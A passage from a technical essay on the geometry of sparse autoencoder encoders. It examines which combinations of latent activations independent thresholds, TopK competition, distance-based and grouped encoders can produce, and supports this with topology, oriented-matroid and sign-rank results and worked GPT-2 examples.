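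Inside the parent's firing region, the regions of the three children overlap in pairs but have no point in common, so they surround a gap, like three planks laid in a triangle. A standard result in topology, the nerve lemma, makes this precise. It implies that the area covered by the children has the same holes as a diagram with a dot for each child, a line between two dots if those children can fire together with the parent, and a filled triangle if all three can. Here the diagram is an empty triangle, so the covered area has a hole. The parent's region is convex and has no holes, so some inputs in it must activate no child.

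Giusti and Itskov prove a general version. Consider a group of latents and ignore the states of all others. No encoder can produce the code if three conditions hold:

- the whole group never fires together;
- some non-empty subset, smaller than the group by at least two, never fires without other members of the group;
- every subset that contains this one and lacks just one member of the group does occur.

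The three-latent code is the case where the group is 123 and the subset is 1. In the example with three children, the group is 1234 and the subset is again 1.

Their proof shows more generally that whenever a non-empty pattern is missing but a larger pattern contains it, the drawing of the additional latents that can fire with the missing pattern must be contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point. Curto calls a violation of this condition a local obstruction. Such obstructions always involve the smaller patterns, because any list of maximal patterns is possible on the non-negative orthant.

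A code without local obstructions doesn't always come from convex regions, though mathematicians suspected for a while that it could. Curto reports a counterexample with five neurons and the patterns 2345, 123, 134, 145, 13, 14, 23, 34, 45, 3 and 4. No open convex regions produce this code, and the proof is not obviously topological. The code also fails the single-flip test for halfspaces in general position, because no other pattern in the list differs from 2345 in just one latent, so no chain of single flips connects it to the others.

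### Halfspaces obey stricter limits than other convex sets

Unlike most convex sets, a halfspace has a convex complement, which further restricts the codes halfspaces can produce. Itskov and colleagues give the example of a code on four latents with the patterns none, 2, 3, 4, 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 123 and 124. Convex regions in the plane can produce this code, but halfspaces in general position cannot, in any number of dimensions.

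Their argument flips the state of latent 2 in every pattern. For a linear-threshold latent, this means reversing the signs of its row and threshold, so if the original code comes from halfspaces, the flipped code does too. The flipped code contains 123 and 124 but not 12 or 1234, so whenever latents 1 and 2 are both on, exactly one of latents 3 and 4 is also on. The convex region where latents 1 and 2 both fire would then have to split into two separate pieces, as in the three-latent example.

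In the original code, exactly one of latents 3 and 4 fires whenever latent 1 is on and latent 2 is off. General convex regions can satisfy this rule because latent 2's region can cut across latent 1's and leave two separate pieces, one for latent 3 and one for latent 4. A halfspace can only cut off one side, leaving a single piece. Gated encoders whose two weight vectors point in different directions can have latents that fire on wedges, so the flipping argument does not apply to them.

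Itskov and colleagues show that a code from halfspaces in general position must have no local obstructions, whichever latents have their on and off states swapped. There are 2^n ways to choose which of n latents to swap, so this condition is much stronger than the one for ordinary convex regions.

They also find other kinds of obstruction, and the same code has one of them. Latents 1 and 2 take all four combinations while latent 3 is on and latent 4 is off, and again while latent 4 is on and latent 3 is off. The hyperplanes of latents 1 and 2 would therefore have to cross in both regions. The set where two hyperplanes cross is flat, so it would contain a straight line from one region to the other, and that line would cross the boundary of latent 3. Around a point where all three boundaries meet, latents 1, 2 and 3 take all eight combinations while latent 4 keeps the same state. The code does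 not contain all of these patterns.

### Listing the patterns in the order of a sweep

Itskov and colleagues found a single property that rules out nearly all of these obstructions. It concerns the polar complex, a shape with two corners for each latent, one for "on" and one for "off". Each pattern becomes a simplex that joins the corners for its n states. If two patterns agree on some latents, their simplices share the corners for those latents' states. With three latents, the corners are those of an octahedron, and the eight conceivable patterns are its eight triangular faces.

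Their theorem is that the polar complex of every such code is shellable, meaning we can build it one simplex at a time so that each new simplex attaches to the earlier ones only along whole sides. Two simplices share a whole side when their patterns differ in just one latent. The theorem therefore guarantees that we can order the patterns so that, for any pattern P and any earlier pattern Q, flipping some latent on which they differ turns P into a pattern that also comes before P. Every code with such an order passes the single-flip test.

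The proof orders the patterns by sweeping a hyperplane across the input space and listing each pattern when the sweep first reaches its region. When the domain is all of R^d, some regions extend backwards without limit, so the sweep meets them from the start. The same method orders these regions using a slice through them, which has one dimension fewer. Every other region begins at a point where d hyperplanes cross. All 2^d combinations of the corresponding d latents occur around that point, each in its own cone, and the new region lies in the only cone entirely ahead of the sweep. Any earlier pattern must therefore differ from the new one on at least one of the d latents. Flipping that latent in the new pattern gives a neighbouring region that the sweep has already reached.

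We can follow the method in the planar example from the first section, where latents 1, 2 and 3 fire when a > 1, b > 1 and a + b > 1.5. We sweep a line across the plane in the direction (2, 1). The line starts far back, where it crosses the regions for 23, 2, none and 1, in that order. It then reaches the region for 3 at the point (0.5, 1), the region for 13 at (1, 0.5) and the region for 123 at (1, 1). When we add 13 to the list of patterns, for instance, it differs from the earlier pattern 2 on all three latents, and flipping latent 1 in 13 gives 3, which is already on the list.

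Some codes pass the single-flip test but are not shellable. For example, the three lines through the origin in the first section produce the patterns none, 1, 13, 123, 23 and 2. These pass the single-flip test, but their six triangles form a band around the octahedron, with two opposite faces missing. Because the band has a hole, no order of its triangles satisfies the shellability condition. The six patterns therefore depend on an exact alignment of the lines. Three rows at 120 degrees with zero thresholds are aligned in the same way, and they turn on one or two latents for every input except the origin, where all three are off.

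### Recognising which codes are possible

Nobody has a complete description of the codes that independent thresholds can produce. Itskov and colleagues leave open whether every code with a shellable polar complex comes from halfspaces, and they think further conditions are probably necessary. Deciding whether a simplicial complex is shellable is NP-hard in general, but Itskov and colleagues suggest that ruling out a code may be easier, because computer algebra software can search its polar complex for certain forbidden holes.

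Kunin and colleagues connect the question to a well-studied problem about oriented matroids. An oriented matroid is a collection of sign patterns that obeys certain rules satisfied by all hyperplane arrangements, and it is representable if some arrangement produces it. *Combinatorial geometry of neural codes, neural data analysis, and neural networks* (2022) describes how to include thresholds by converting an arrangement in R^d into one through the origin in R^(d+1), where the thresholds become coefficients on the extra coordinate.

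Some oriented matroids obey every rule but are not representable. Kunin and colleagues give an example with nine curves in the plane, six of them straight and three bent. Any two of the curves cross only once, as straight lines do. Their regions pass the single-flip test, but no nine straight lines divide the plane in the same way, because Pappus's theorem forces certain points of any straight-line drawing to lie on one line.

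Deciding whether an oriented matroid is representable is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is NP-hard even for hyperplanes through the origin in three dimensions. So it is already NP-hard to decide whether a given list of patterns is the code of some encoder with three-dimensional inputs and zero thresholds, ignoring inputs on the boundaries.

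Kunin and colleagues deduce from this that recognising codes of general convex regions is at least as hard, and they leave open whether any algorithm can always do it. An algorithm does exist in principle for halfspaces. Itskov and colleagues prove that the domain can always be the inside of a polytope built from one input for each pattern, and that n dimensions are enough for n latents. The question is then whether finitely many real numbers can satisfy a finite set of polynomial conditions. Alfred Tarski's decision procedure can answer any such question, but it is far too slow for an encoder with thousands of latents.

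A simple checklist of combinatorial rules may not exist either. Mayhew, Newman and Whittle proved a related result about matroids, which are oriented matroids without the signs. They showed that no single sentence in a logical language rich enough to state the usual matroid axioms can distinguish the representable matroids from the rest. Kunin and colleagues take this as a sign that convex codes probably have no such description.

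### Nearly all codes are out of reach

A code on n latents is any set of activation patterns, so there are 2^(2^n) codes, or 256 for three latents. In the plane, three latents in general position produce all but one of the eight possible patterns. Reversing the signs of rows and thresholds can make any pattern the missing one, so three such latents can produce only 8 of the 256 codes on the whole plane.

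For larger n, a theorem about points gives an upper limit. In *Upper bounds for configurations and polytopes in R^d* (1986), Goodman and Pollack proved that n numbered points in R^d, no d + 1 of which lie on a common hyperplane, have fewer than n^(d(d+1)n) possible order types. The order type records, for each hyperplane through d of the points, which of the other points lie on each side.

To apply this to an encoder, combine each row with its threshold into the vector (w_i, −t_i) in R^(d+1), and add one more vector for the constant coordinate. After reversing some of these n + 1 vectors if necessary, we can rescale them so that they all end on the same d-dimensional flat, where they become n + 1 points. The order type of these points, together with a record of which vectors we reversed, fixes the code on R^d. The number of possible codes in general position is therefore less than

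2^(n+1) · (n+1)^(d(d+1)(n+1)).

For 20 latents in the plane, this is about 2^574, compared with 2^1,048,576 families of patterns. A smaller convex domain allows more codes, because it can leave out some of the regions. But 20 lines make at most 211 regions, so the number of codes over all convex domains in the plane is below 2^786.

The count is small because a code depends only on the signs of certain determinants, which are polynomials in the weights and thresholds. A theorem of Milnor and Thom leads to a limit on how many sign combinations a set of polynomials can take. *The Number Of Polytopes, Configurations And Real Matroids* uses this limit to obtain sharp upper and lower bounds on the number of representable oriented matroids. For fixed d, the exponent in the number of codes on R^d grows roughly like n·log n as n grows, while the exponent in the number of families grows like 2^n.

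For an encoder stored on a computer, we can find a limit without geometry by counting bits. In the GPT-2 example, with 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, the rows and thresholds contain about 18.9 million numbers, which take up about 605 million bits at 32 bits each. The encoders that this format can store therefore produce at most 2^605,000,000 different codes on any one domain, whereas there are 2^(2^24576) families.

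## Can any pattern be assigned when the inputs form separate clusters?

Most of the impossibility proofs in the previous section use a straight line between two inputs and require every point on that line to belong to the domain. Real data need not meet this condition, because any finite set of activations consists of isolated points, and a language model's activations may form clusters with empty space between them. An encoder can then satisfy a seemingly impossible rule on the data, because the patterns that violate it occur only in the gaps.

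A weaker question is whether, given N activations and a choice of which latents should fire on each, some encoder produces all of these supports. Each latent has its own row and threshold, so we can consider each latent separately. An encoder exists exactly when, for every latent, some hyperplane has all the inputs that should activate the latent strictly on one side, and no other inputs on that side.

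For example, no encoder in general position can make an even number of latents fire on every input in a convex domain, unless only one pattern occurs there. But an encoder in the plane can do this when the inputs form four tight clusters. One such encoder has three latents, which fire on an input (a, b) when a + b, a − 2b and b − 2a, respectively, exceed 1.

| Centre of cluster (a, b) | a + b | a − 2b | b − 2a | Latents on |
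|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1, 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −4 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| (−2, −2) | −4 | 2 | 2 | 2, 3 |

Every input within 0.44 of a centre has the same pattern as that centre. The three scores add up to zero on every input, so the encoder guarantees one part of the rule, that the three latents never all fire together. The other part, that no latent fires alone, comes from where the clusters lie. Each latent does fire alone somewhere in the plane, but not in any cluster.

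### When does a separating hyperplane exist?

Zhang and colleagues answer this with convex hulls. Let C be the set of inputs on which a latent should fire and D the set of all other inputs. One latent can separate them if and only if

Conv(C) ∩ closure(Conv(D)) = ∅,

where Conv means the convex hull and the closure of a set adds its limit points. For finite data, the closure changes nothing.

If the two hulls are disjoint, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the shortest segment between them separates C from D. If the hulls share a point, separation is impossible. The shared point is a weighted average of inputs in C, so its score would have to be above the threshold, but it is also a weighted average of inputs in D, so its score would have to be at or below the threshold.

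A shared point therefore proves that no suitable latent exists. For example, no latent can fire at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not at (1, 0) or (0, 1), because both pairs have the average (0.5, 0.5). By a theorem of Paul Kirchberger, if no hyperplane separates two finite sets in R^d, then some subset of at most d + 2 of the inputs cannot be separated either. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so such a subset needs at most 770 of them.

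A cluster with others all around it fails this test, but several latents read together may still pick it out. Zhang and colleagues show that a finite group of latents can all fire on C, and never all fire on an input in D, if and only if

Conv(C) ∩ closure(D) = ∅.

Now the only requirement is that the convex hull of C contains no input in D. Each latent in the group can exclude different inputs, so with finite data one latent for each input in D is always enough. The requirement is also necessary, because the region where the whole group fires is convex and so contains the hull of C. If every pair of clusters is linearly separable, a group needs only one latent for each of the other clusters.

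Some concepts fail even this weaker condition. If the inputs for a child concept lie in the middle of its parent's inputs, no group of latents can pick out "parent but not child", because the convex hull of the parent's other inputs contains the child's inputs.

The planar experiment in the first section illustrates both conditions. In that experiment, seven latents together matched a surrounded cluster much better than any single latent did. The data consisted of eight disjoint clusters of 10,000 points each, and the autoencoders had eight latents per input dimension. Zhang and colleagues ranked the latents by how well each matched a cluster on its own, took the inputs on which the top few all fired, and reported the best of ten training runs.

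A sparse encoder may use several latents to identify a cluster even when other clusters don't surround it. With an average of nine latents active per input, the best single latent for a cluster at the edge had an F1 of 0.475, while three latents together scored 0.996. A single line could have separated that cluster perfectly, and at other settings a single latent did.

### How many activations can take arbitrary supports?

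Any pattern can be assigned to N activations if they are affinely independent, meaning that the vectors (x_j, −1) are linearly independent. This requires N to be at most d + 1. For each latent, the equations w·x_j − t = 1 for the inputs that should activate it and w·x_j − t = −1 for the others then always have a solution (w, t). This holds for any number of latents, since each has its own w and t. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, latents could have any supports on 769 affinely independent activations, with any exclusions or implications among them.

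With d + 2 activations in R^d, a latent can no longer produce every pattern. Johann Radon proved in 1921 that any d + 2 points in R^d can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, so no latent can fire on every point in one group and none in the other.

Beyond that point, Cover's count from an earlier section gives the number of assignments one latent can produce, with the N activations in place of the latents and d + 1 in place of d, because the threshold acts as an extra dimension. For activations in general position, this is exactly half of the 2^N conceivable assignments when N = 2(d + 1), or 1,538 for GPT-2 small. The fraction drops steeply around this value. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives an approximation for large N, which implies that one latent can produce a random assignment about 99% of the time with 1,450 activations and 6%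 of the time with 1,600.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders on far more activations than this, but with sparse supports rather than random ones. Sparsity does not make arbitrary assignments possible when the activations are fixed. For example, if each of a million activations in 768 dimensions should activate 32 of 24,576 latents, an average latent has to fire on about 1,300 activations. There are about 2^14330 sets of that size, but by Cover's formula one latent can pick out at most about 2^9050 sets of any size. So wherever the million activations lie, a latent can pick out almost none of the sets of 1,300.

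### What if the model could place its activations freely?

The situation changes if we can also choose the positions of the activations. We can write the desired supports as a table with one row per input and one column per latent, with +1 where the latent should fire and −1 elsewhere. If an encoder produces these supports, the numbers w_i·x_j − t_i have the same signs as the table, once each threshold is raised slightly to make any zeros negative. These numbers form a matrix of rank at most d + 1, because it is the product of a matrix with rows (x_j, −1) and a matrix with columns (w_i, t_i).

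*Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) studies the sign rank of a table of signs, which is the smallest rank of any matrix with those signs. An encoder with d-dimensional inputs can produce only tables of sign rank at most d + 1. Conversely, if the sign rank is at most d, some choice of activations and encoder rows produces the table, even with every threshold at zero. When the sign rank is exactly d + 1, some tables can be produced and others cannot. For example, the table of all eight patterns on three latents has sign rank 3, but three latents with two-dimensional inputs can produce at most seven of them.

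Most square tables need many dimensions. *Widths and rigidity* (2022) gives an upper bound, based on work by Alon, Frankl and Rödl, on the number of N × N tables with sign rank at most r:

(4eN/r)^(2rN).

For r = N/15, this is about 2^(0.98·N²), a vanishing fraction of the 2^(N²) tables, so nearly all tables have a sign rank above N/15. With 24,576 inputs and as many latents, that means a sign rank above 1,638, but GPT-2 small allows at most 769. If the supports were chosen by coin toss, almost certainly no placement of the activations would make them reachable.

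Sparse tables have a much lower sign rank. If at most k latents are on for each input, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many inputs or latents there are, by an argument much like the cyclic construction described earlier. For k = 32 the limit is 65. The bound from *Widths and rigidity* also shows that this limit can't be lowered very far. There are about 2^(349·N) tables with 24,576 latents, N = 24,576 inputs and exactly 32 latents on per input. Far fewer tables of that size have a sign rank of 12 or less, so nearly all of these sparse tables have a sign rank between 13 and 65.

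Exclusions and implications can reduce the requirement further. If exactly one latent fires on each input, and each latent fires on at least one input, the table has sign rank 3 for any number of latents that is four or more. The weekday latents, whose rows lie on a circle, show how two dimensions and a threshold suffice. But on a convex domain, at most two latents can divide nearly all the inputs this way.

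A similar result covers whole hierarchies. Suppose no two latents show all four on/off combinations in the table, so that every pair obeys an exclusion, an implication or the rule that at least one of the two is on. Alon and colleagues give a short proof of an older theorem that such a table has sign rank at most 3. After setting aside duplicate rows and latents that never change, they show that some latent has one state on a single input and the opposite state on all the others. They remove that latent, place the inputs of the remaining table on a circle by the same method, and add a line that cuts off a small arc around the exceptional input. If another input differs from the exceptional one only in this latent, they place it just outside the arc.

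If the concepts form a tree, the inputs can be placed around a circle so that those belonging to each concept are next to one another. A line can separate any run of neighbouring points from the rest, so each concept can have a latent that fires on exactly its own inputs. On these data, the latent for "s" can fire whenever the latent for "st" or "sh" does, which is impossible on all of R^d.

The saving depends on every pair of latents obeying a rule. Alon and colleagues prove that when some pairs show all four combinations but no three latents show all eight, the sign rank of an N × N table can grow roughly like √N. This can happen even if no two latents fire together on more than one input. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) counts such tables by starting from one with about N^1.5 plus signs and changing any of them to minus signs. These changes cannot create new overlaps, and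 the resulting tables greatly outnumber those of low sign rank.

If a language model could place its activations freely, 768 dimensions would be more than enough for any table with 32 latents on per input, including one that satisfied every desired exclusion and implication. But an autoencoder is trained on activations that the language model has already placed, so whether it can produce a given table depends on where those activations are. Linear programming can check this one latent at a time. When the placement is free, even deciding whether a table has sign rank at most 3 is as hard as deciding whether an oriented matroid is representable, the problem described in the previous section.

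### Inputs that fall between clusters

Averaging two activations can break an inherited rule. In the example with four clusters, an even number of latents fire on every input in the clusters. But the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), where the three scores are 2, −1 and −1, so only latent 1 fires.

More generally, consider a straight line from an activation x to an activation y. Latent i fires on x but not on y, and latent j fires on y but not on x. Write s_i(x) for latent i's score on x. Because scores are linear, latent i switches off after the fraction

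λ_i = (s_i(x) − t_i)/(s_i(x) − s_i(y))

of the way from x to y. The same formula gives the fraction λ_j at which latent j switches on. The two latents exclude each other along the whole line if and only if λ_i ≤ λ_j. If λ_i is smaller than λ_j, neither fires between the two crossings.

The weekday latents on a circle show both outcomes. Suppose their common threshold is 1 and the data form a tight cluster at distance R from the origin in each day's direction. For any R between 1 and 1.6, exactly one latent fires on each cluster. If R = 1.2, neither Monday's nor Tuesday's latent fires between 44% and 56% of the way from Monday's cluster to Tuesday's. If R = 1.5, both fire from 11% to 89% of the way. The average of a Monday activation and a Tuesday activation activates no latents in the first case and two in the second, even though the encoder is the same and each cluster still activates exactly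 one latent.

The loss depends only on the data, so training does not control where boundaries run through the gaps between clusters. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the plane with twelve partly overlapping clusters. They sampled extra points from the space between the clusters, then chose groups of latents to match each cluster while excluding these points. When the extra points made up 20% of the evaluation, only about 1% of them fell inside the regions of the chosen groups.

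The groups that achieved that low figure were less accurate on the clusters. With no extra points, the best groups from ReLU autoencoders had an error of 0.0235. When the extra points made up 80% of the evaluation, the chosen groups' error on the clusters rose to 0.0429. Hyperplanes that Zhang and colleagues constructed directly, without an autoencoder, had a total error of 0.0033 at that setting, compared with 0.0089 for the trained latents. Better boundaries therefore existed in the same plane, but the trained autoencoders had not learned them.

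## What can encoders whose latents compete do that independent thresholds cannot?

In a TopK encoder, unlike one with independent thresholds, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores. The encoder computes the same kind of linear scores, keeps the k highest and sets the other latents to zero. It usually also sets any negative scores among the k to zero. A latent therefore fires when its score is positive and fewer than k other latents score higher, and at most k latents fire for any input.

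### The shape of a TopK firing region

Latent i has score s_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i. It outranks latent j when (w_i − w_j)·x > b_j − b_i, which describes a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to w_i − w_j. A pattern with k latents on occurs where each of those latents has a positive score and outranks each of the other n − k. This region is convex, but it depends on many more inequalities than before. The GPT-2 example with k = 32 has 32 × 24,544, or about 785,000, comparisons. Hindupur and colleagues show that without biases, each region is a cone with its tip at the origin, so the pattern depends only on the input's direction.

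A single latent's firing region is the union of the regions of all patterns that include it. This union lies inside the halfspace where the latent's score is positive, but it need not be convex or even connected. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input x, k = 2 and three latents with scores 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. Latent 1 is off when x is between −1 and 1, because both other scores exceed 1 there. It fires when x is below −1 or above 1, because one of the other scores is then less than 1.

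Competition may help latents pick out concepts that halfspaces handle badly. In the planar experiment with a surrounded cluster, the best single TopK latent had an F1 of 0.441, little better than the best ReLU latent. But three TopK latents together reached 0.958, a higher score than seven ReLU latents reached. Zhang and colleagues also tested fifteen concepts from real data (ten classes of photographs and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews). For twelve of them, a single TopK latent achieved the best score of either design. They suggest that such a latent benefits from boundaries that its competitors supply. If so, its encoder row alone is not enough to explain when it fires.

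### Exactly one of three latents

Suppose three latents have rows of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another, with no biases and k = 1. The rows add up to zero, so the three scores do too. The scores are not all zero on a non-zero input, so the highest is positive and its latent fires. Exactly one latent is therefore on for every non-zero input, except along three rays where two latents tie. Each latent fires on a 120-degree wedge centred on its row.

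An encoder that keeps only the largest latent (k = 1) can divide a convex domain among any number of latents, whereas with independent thresholds at most two latents can divide nearly all of it between them. For example, seven encoder rows, one for each weekday, spaced evenly around a circle give each day a wedge of about 51 degrees, with no gap between neighbouring days where every latent is inactive.

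When an input crosses from one wedge into the next, one latent turns off as another turns on. The pattern changes directly from 1 to 2 without passing through "none" or 12. The single-flip test no longer applies, because it requires each latent to have its own boundary. A TopK encoder still has some boundaries that flip only one latent, where that latent's score reaches zero and fewer than k other latents have positive scores.

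These swaps make the autoencoder's output jump, whereas a ReLU encoder's output changes continuously. Suppose the decoder directions equal the encoder rows, and an input of length R lies on the boundary between the first two wedges. Both latents score R/2, so a tiny movement across the boundary changes the reconstruction from (R/2)w_1 to (R/2)w_2, a distance of 0.87R.

### When competition switches off a parent

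TopK can also give a parent latent three exclusive and exhaustive children. Let the input be (a, b, p), and let the three children's rows lie at 120 degrees to each other in the plane of a and b, starting with (1, 0, 0). The parent's row is (0, 0, 1), there are no biases, and k = 2. When the parent fires, only one other latent can fire, and it is the child with the highest score. Exactly one child therefore fires with the parent, except at ties and when a and b are both zero.

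| Input (a, b, p) | Children's scores | Parent's score | On with independent thresholds of zero | On with TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 2, −1, −1 | 1 | child 1, parent | child 1, parent |
| (1.2, 1.5, 1) | 1.2, 0.7, −1.9 | 1 | children 1 and 2, parent | child 1, parent |
| (1.2, 1.5, 0.5) | 1.2, 0.7, −1.9 | 0.5 | children 1 and 2, parent | children 1 and 2 |

On the last input, two children outrank the parent and switch it off, even though its score is positive. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. To measure its effect on a group of latents, let P be the set of inputs on which all their scores are positive, Q the set on which they all actually fire, and I the part of P outside Q. If the group stands for a concept C, then

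error(Q) = error(P) + share of inputs in both C and I − share of inputs in I but not in C,

where the error is the share of inputs that the group misses or wrongly includes. Interference does harm when it removes inputs that belong to the concept and helps when it removes inputs that don't. The formula compares the two rules on the same scores, whereas ReLU and TopK autoencoders trained separately will have different scores.

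Rank interference can break an implication by turning off the parent and leaving the child on, but it cannot break an exclusion. If two latents never have positive scores on the same input, they never fire together under TopK either, because the ranking only turns latents off.

For example, let a parent have the score w·x − 1 and its child the score 2w·x − 4. With independent thresholds, the parent fires when w·x > 1 and the child when w·x > 2, so the child implies the parent for every x in R^d. If the two latents compete with k = 1, the parent fires when w·x is between 1 and 3, and the child fires above 3. They never fire together, so the child now excludes the parent instead of implying it. The child wins above 3 because its row is twice as long. With independent thresholds, we could halve its row and threshold without changing when it fires.

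An implication still holds under TopK if the parent scores at least as high as the child whenever the child fires, and ties go to the parent. The hierarchy for non-negative features in an earlier section meets the first condition, because all its thresholds are equal and no child's row exceeds its parent's in any coordinate. If k is too small for a whole branch, the most specific latents in that branch turn off first. Training need not produce scores ordered this way. In TopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that when a child fired without its parent, the parent's score was usually positive but too low to make the top k.

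### One limit for every input

A TopK encoder prevents any k + 1 latents from all firing at once. With k = 32, this does not stop the latents for Monday and Tuesday from firing together. A designer can set k but cannot choose which particular latents exclude each other.

The limit is also the same for simple and complicated inputs. Hindupur and colleagues trained autoencoders on five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK encoders used the same number of latents for every cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

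BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. For B inputs, it keeps the kB highest scores in the batch, so one input can activate more latents than another. This is equivalent to using one cutoff θ for all scores in the batch, but θ depends on which inputs are in the batch. An encoder that processes inputs separately needs a fixed θ. Latent i then fires when w_i·x > θ − b_i, which is an independent threshold. Competition may have influenced the weights during training, but the encoder with fixed θ is subject to all the limits on halfspaces.

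### Which sets of latents can be the top k?

Without biases, an input x makes a set S the top k when a hyperplane perpendicular to x separates the rows in S from all the others. Such an input exists exactly when the convex hulls of the rows in S and of the remaining rows do not intersect. If all rows have the same length, the highest-scoring rows are also the nearest to x. Weller and colleagues therefore relate the reachable sets to the cells of an order-k Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to which k points are nearest. They note that the number of cells is notoriously hard to bound tightly.

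The same question arises for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to the k highest-scoring of N sub-networks, called experts. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* that this selection multiplies a network's capacity by C(N, k), the number of possible sets of experts. Every set would occur if the N scores could take any values, but linear scores computed from a d-dimensional input lie in a flat of at most d dimensions in the space of scores, so some sets may never be selected.

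Suppose k = 2 and the encoder's four rows lie at the corners of a square. Except when scores tie, the encoder never selects both corners of a diagonal, because the diagonals cross and no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. *MoRE* (2026) uses the same arrangement in r dimensions, with 2^r experts at the corners of a cube, and proves by symmetry that the router selects every expert with equal probability. The square is the case r = 2, so an encoder can use all its latents equally often and still be unable to produce some combinations.

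Too few dimensions can rule out nearly all sets of latents. If the rows of the 24,576 latents in the GPT-2 example lay on a circle, only 24,576 of the roughly 2^349 sets of 32 could be the top 32, one for each run of 32 neighbouring rows.

In 2k dimensions, every set of k latents can be the top k. The cyclic construction in an earlier section achieves this by giving the chosen latents scores above a common positive value and all others scores below it. Fewer dimensions are not enough once n is at least 3k, because Radon's theorem then gives a set of k rows whose convex hull meets the hull of the others. Competition therefore doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed to reach every sparse pattern.

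Weller and colleagues extrapolated from experiments on pairs of documents and estimated that 768 dimensions would stop being enough at about 1.7 million documents. This limit comes from their training method and not the geometry, since four dimensions are enough for every pair among any number of documents.

Bangachev and colleagues prove that if an encoder needs only N particular supports instead of all of them, on the order of k·log(min(n, N)) dimensions are enough for a margin of about 1/(2√k). They also show that if every set of k latents is reachable with margin m, every set of up to k + 2mk latents is reachable too. For k = 32 and a margin of 0.088, every set of up to 37 latents is reachable.

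### Competition based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, in which each latent i has a prototype w_i, a point in the input space. The latent's score is y_i = −λ‖x − w_i‖², where λ is a positive number learned in training, so latents with nearer prototypes score higher. A function called sparsemax then sets a cutoff τ so that the amounts by which scores exceed τ add up to 1. Latent i outputs y_i − τ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. At least one latent is therefore on for every input, but the number can vary between inputs.

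With two prototypes, the latent for the nearer one fires alone except in a strip midway between them, where both fire. The strip has width 1/(λ‖w_1 − w_2‖), so it narrows as λ grows. It never disappears, because the activations change continuously and always sum to 1, so one latent can only fade out while another fades in. SpaDE thus avoids the jumps of TopK, but it cannot ensure that exactly one latent fires on every input if more than one latent is ever used.

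An encoder whose latents share a threshold τ and have activations that sum to 1 can make two latents exclude each other on all of R^d without opposite rows. This happens when a third prototype lies halfway between theirs, at distance D from each, and λD² is at least 1. The middle latent's score is always the average of the two outer scores plus λD². If both outer latents fired, their scores would exceed τ, so the middle latent's activation would be greater than λD² and would exceed the total of 1, which is impossible.

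Hindupur and colleagues compared the designs on six clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternating between distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not any inner one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster and at most about 0.5 for an inner one. TopK latents did moderately badly on both, although their regions can be more flexible than halfspaces. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both. In the 128-dimensional experiment, it also adapted the number of active latents to the dimension of each cluster.

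These results favour SpaDE partly because the clusters suit an encoder based on distance. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents may become too specialised, splitting one concept into several. They also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, so their study provides little evidence about parent and child latents that should fire together.

### Choosing latents one after another

Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose unit direction f_i has the highest dot product with x, subtracts (f_i·x)f_i from x, and repeats the search on the remainder, which is perpendicular to f_i. If another latent's direction f_j has cosine ρ with f_i, its dot product with the remainder is (f_j − ρf_i)·x, which excludes the part of x that lies along f_i.

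When an input points exactly in Monday's direction, the first step of matching pursuit leaves nothing behind, so only Monday's latent fires, whatever the input's length. In the earlier weekday encoder with thresholds of 1, the latents for Sunday and Tuesday also fire once the length exceeds about 1.6. Matching pursuit reduces this overlap, but an input that mixes Monday and Tuesday can still activate both latents.

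It does prevent two latents with the same direction from being chosen in successive steps, but subtracting other directions may later bring back part of the direction already removed. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant, refits all the coefficients at each step. This keeps the remainder perpendicular to every chosen direction, so two latents with the same direction never fire together. With independent thresholds, one of the two would never fire without the other. Each step requires a new search through all the latents, so activating 32 latents takes 32 steps.

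### Building the groups into the encoder

If a designer knows which latents should exclude one another, they can group those latents and have each group compete separately. Suppose seven day latents have encoder rows around a circle in one plane, twelve month latents have encoder rows around a circle in a second, perpendicular plane, and only the highest-scoring latent in each group fires. Then exactly one day latent and one month latent fire on nearly every input, and four dimensions are enough for all 84 combinations to occur. TopK with k = 2 on all nineteen latents would sometimes activate two day latents and no month latent.

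Block-sparse encoders also divide latents into groups, but turn each group on or off as a whole, so its latents fire only together. Independent thresholds can guarantee this only if all their boundaries coincide. In one block-sparse encoder, a group turns on when the vector of its scores is longer than a threshold. With rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a threshold of 1, the group is on everywhere outside the unit circle. It is on at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) but off halfway between them, so its region is not convex. Such a group could represent the days of the week as positions around a circle. Monday and Tuesday would then have the same activation pattern and differ only in the latents' values.

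If each group's competition always has one winner, one day latent is on even for inputs that have nothing to do with days. A hierarchical encoder can prevent this by letting a child latent fire only if its parent does, a constraint that holds for every input, whatever the weights. If the children have ordinary thresholds, each child's region is the intersection of its own halfspace with its parent's region, so the parent can still fire alone. If the parent instead turns on a competition with one winner among its children, exactly one child fires whenever the parent does. A latent for names of days can then have seven mutually exclusive and exhaustive children.

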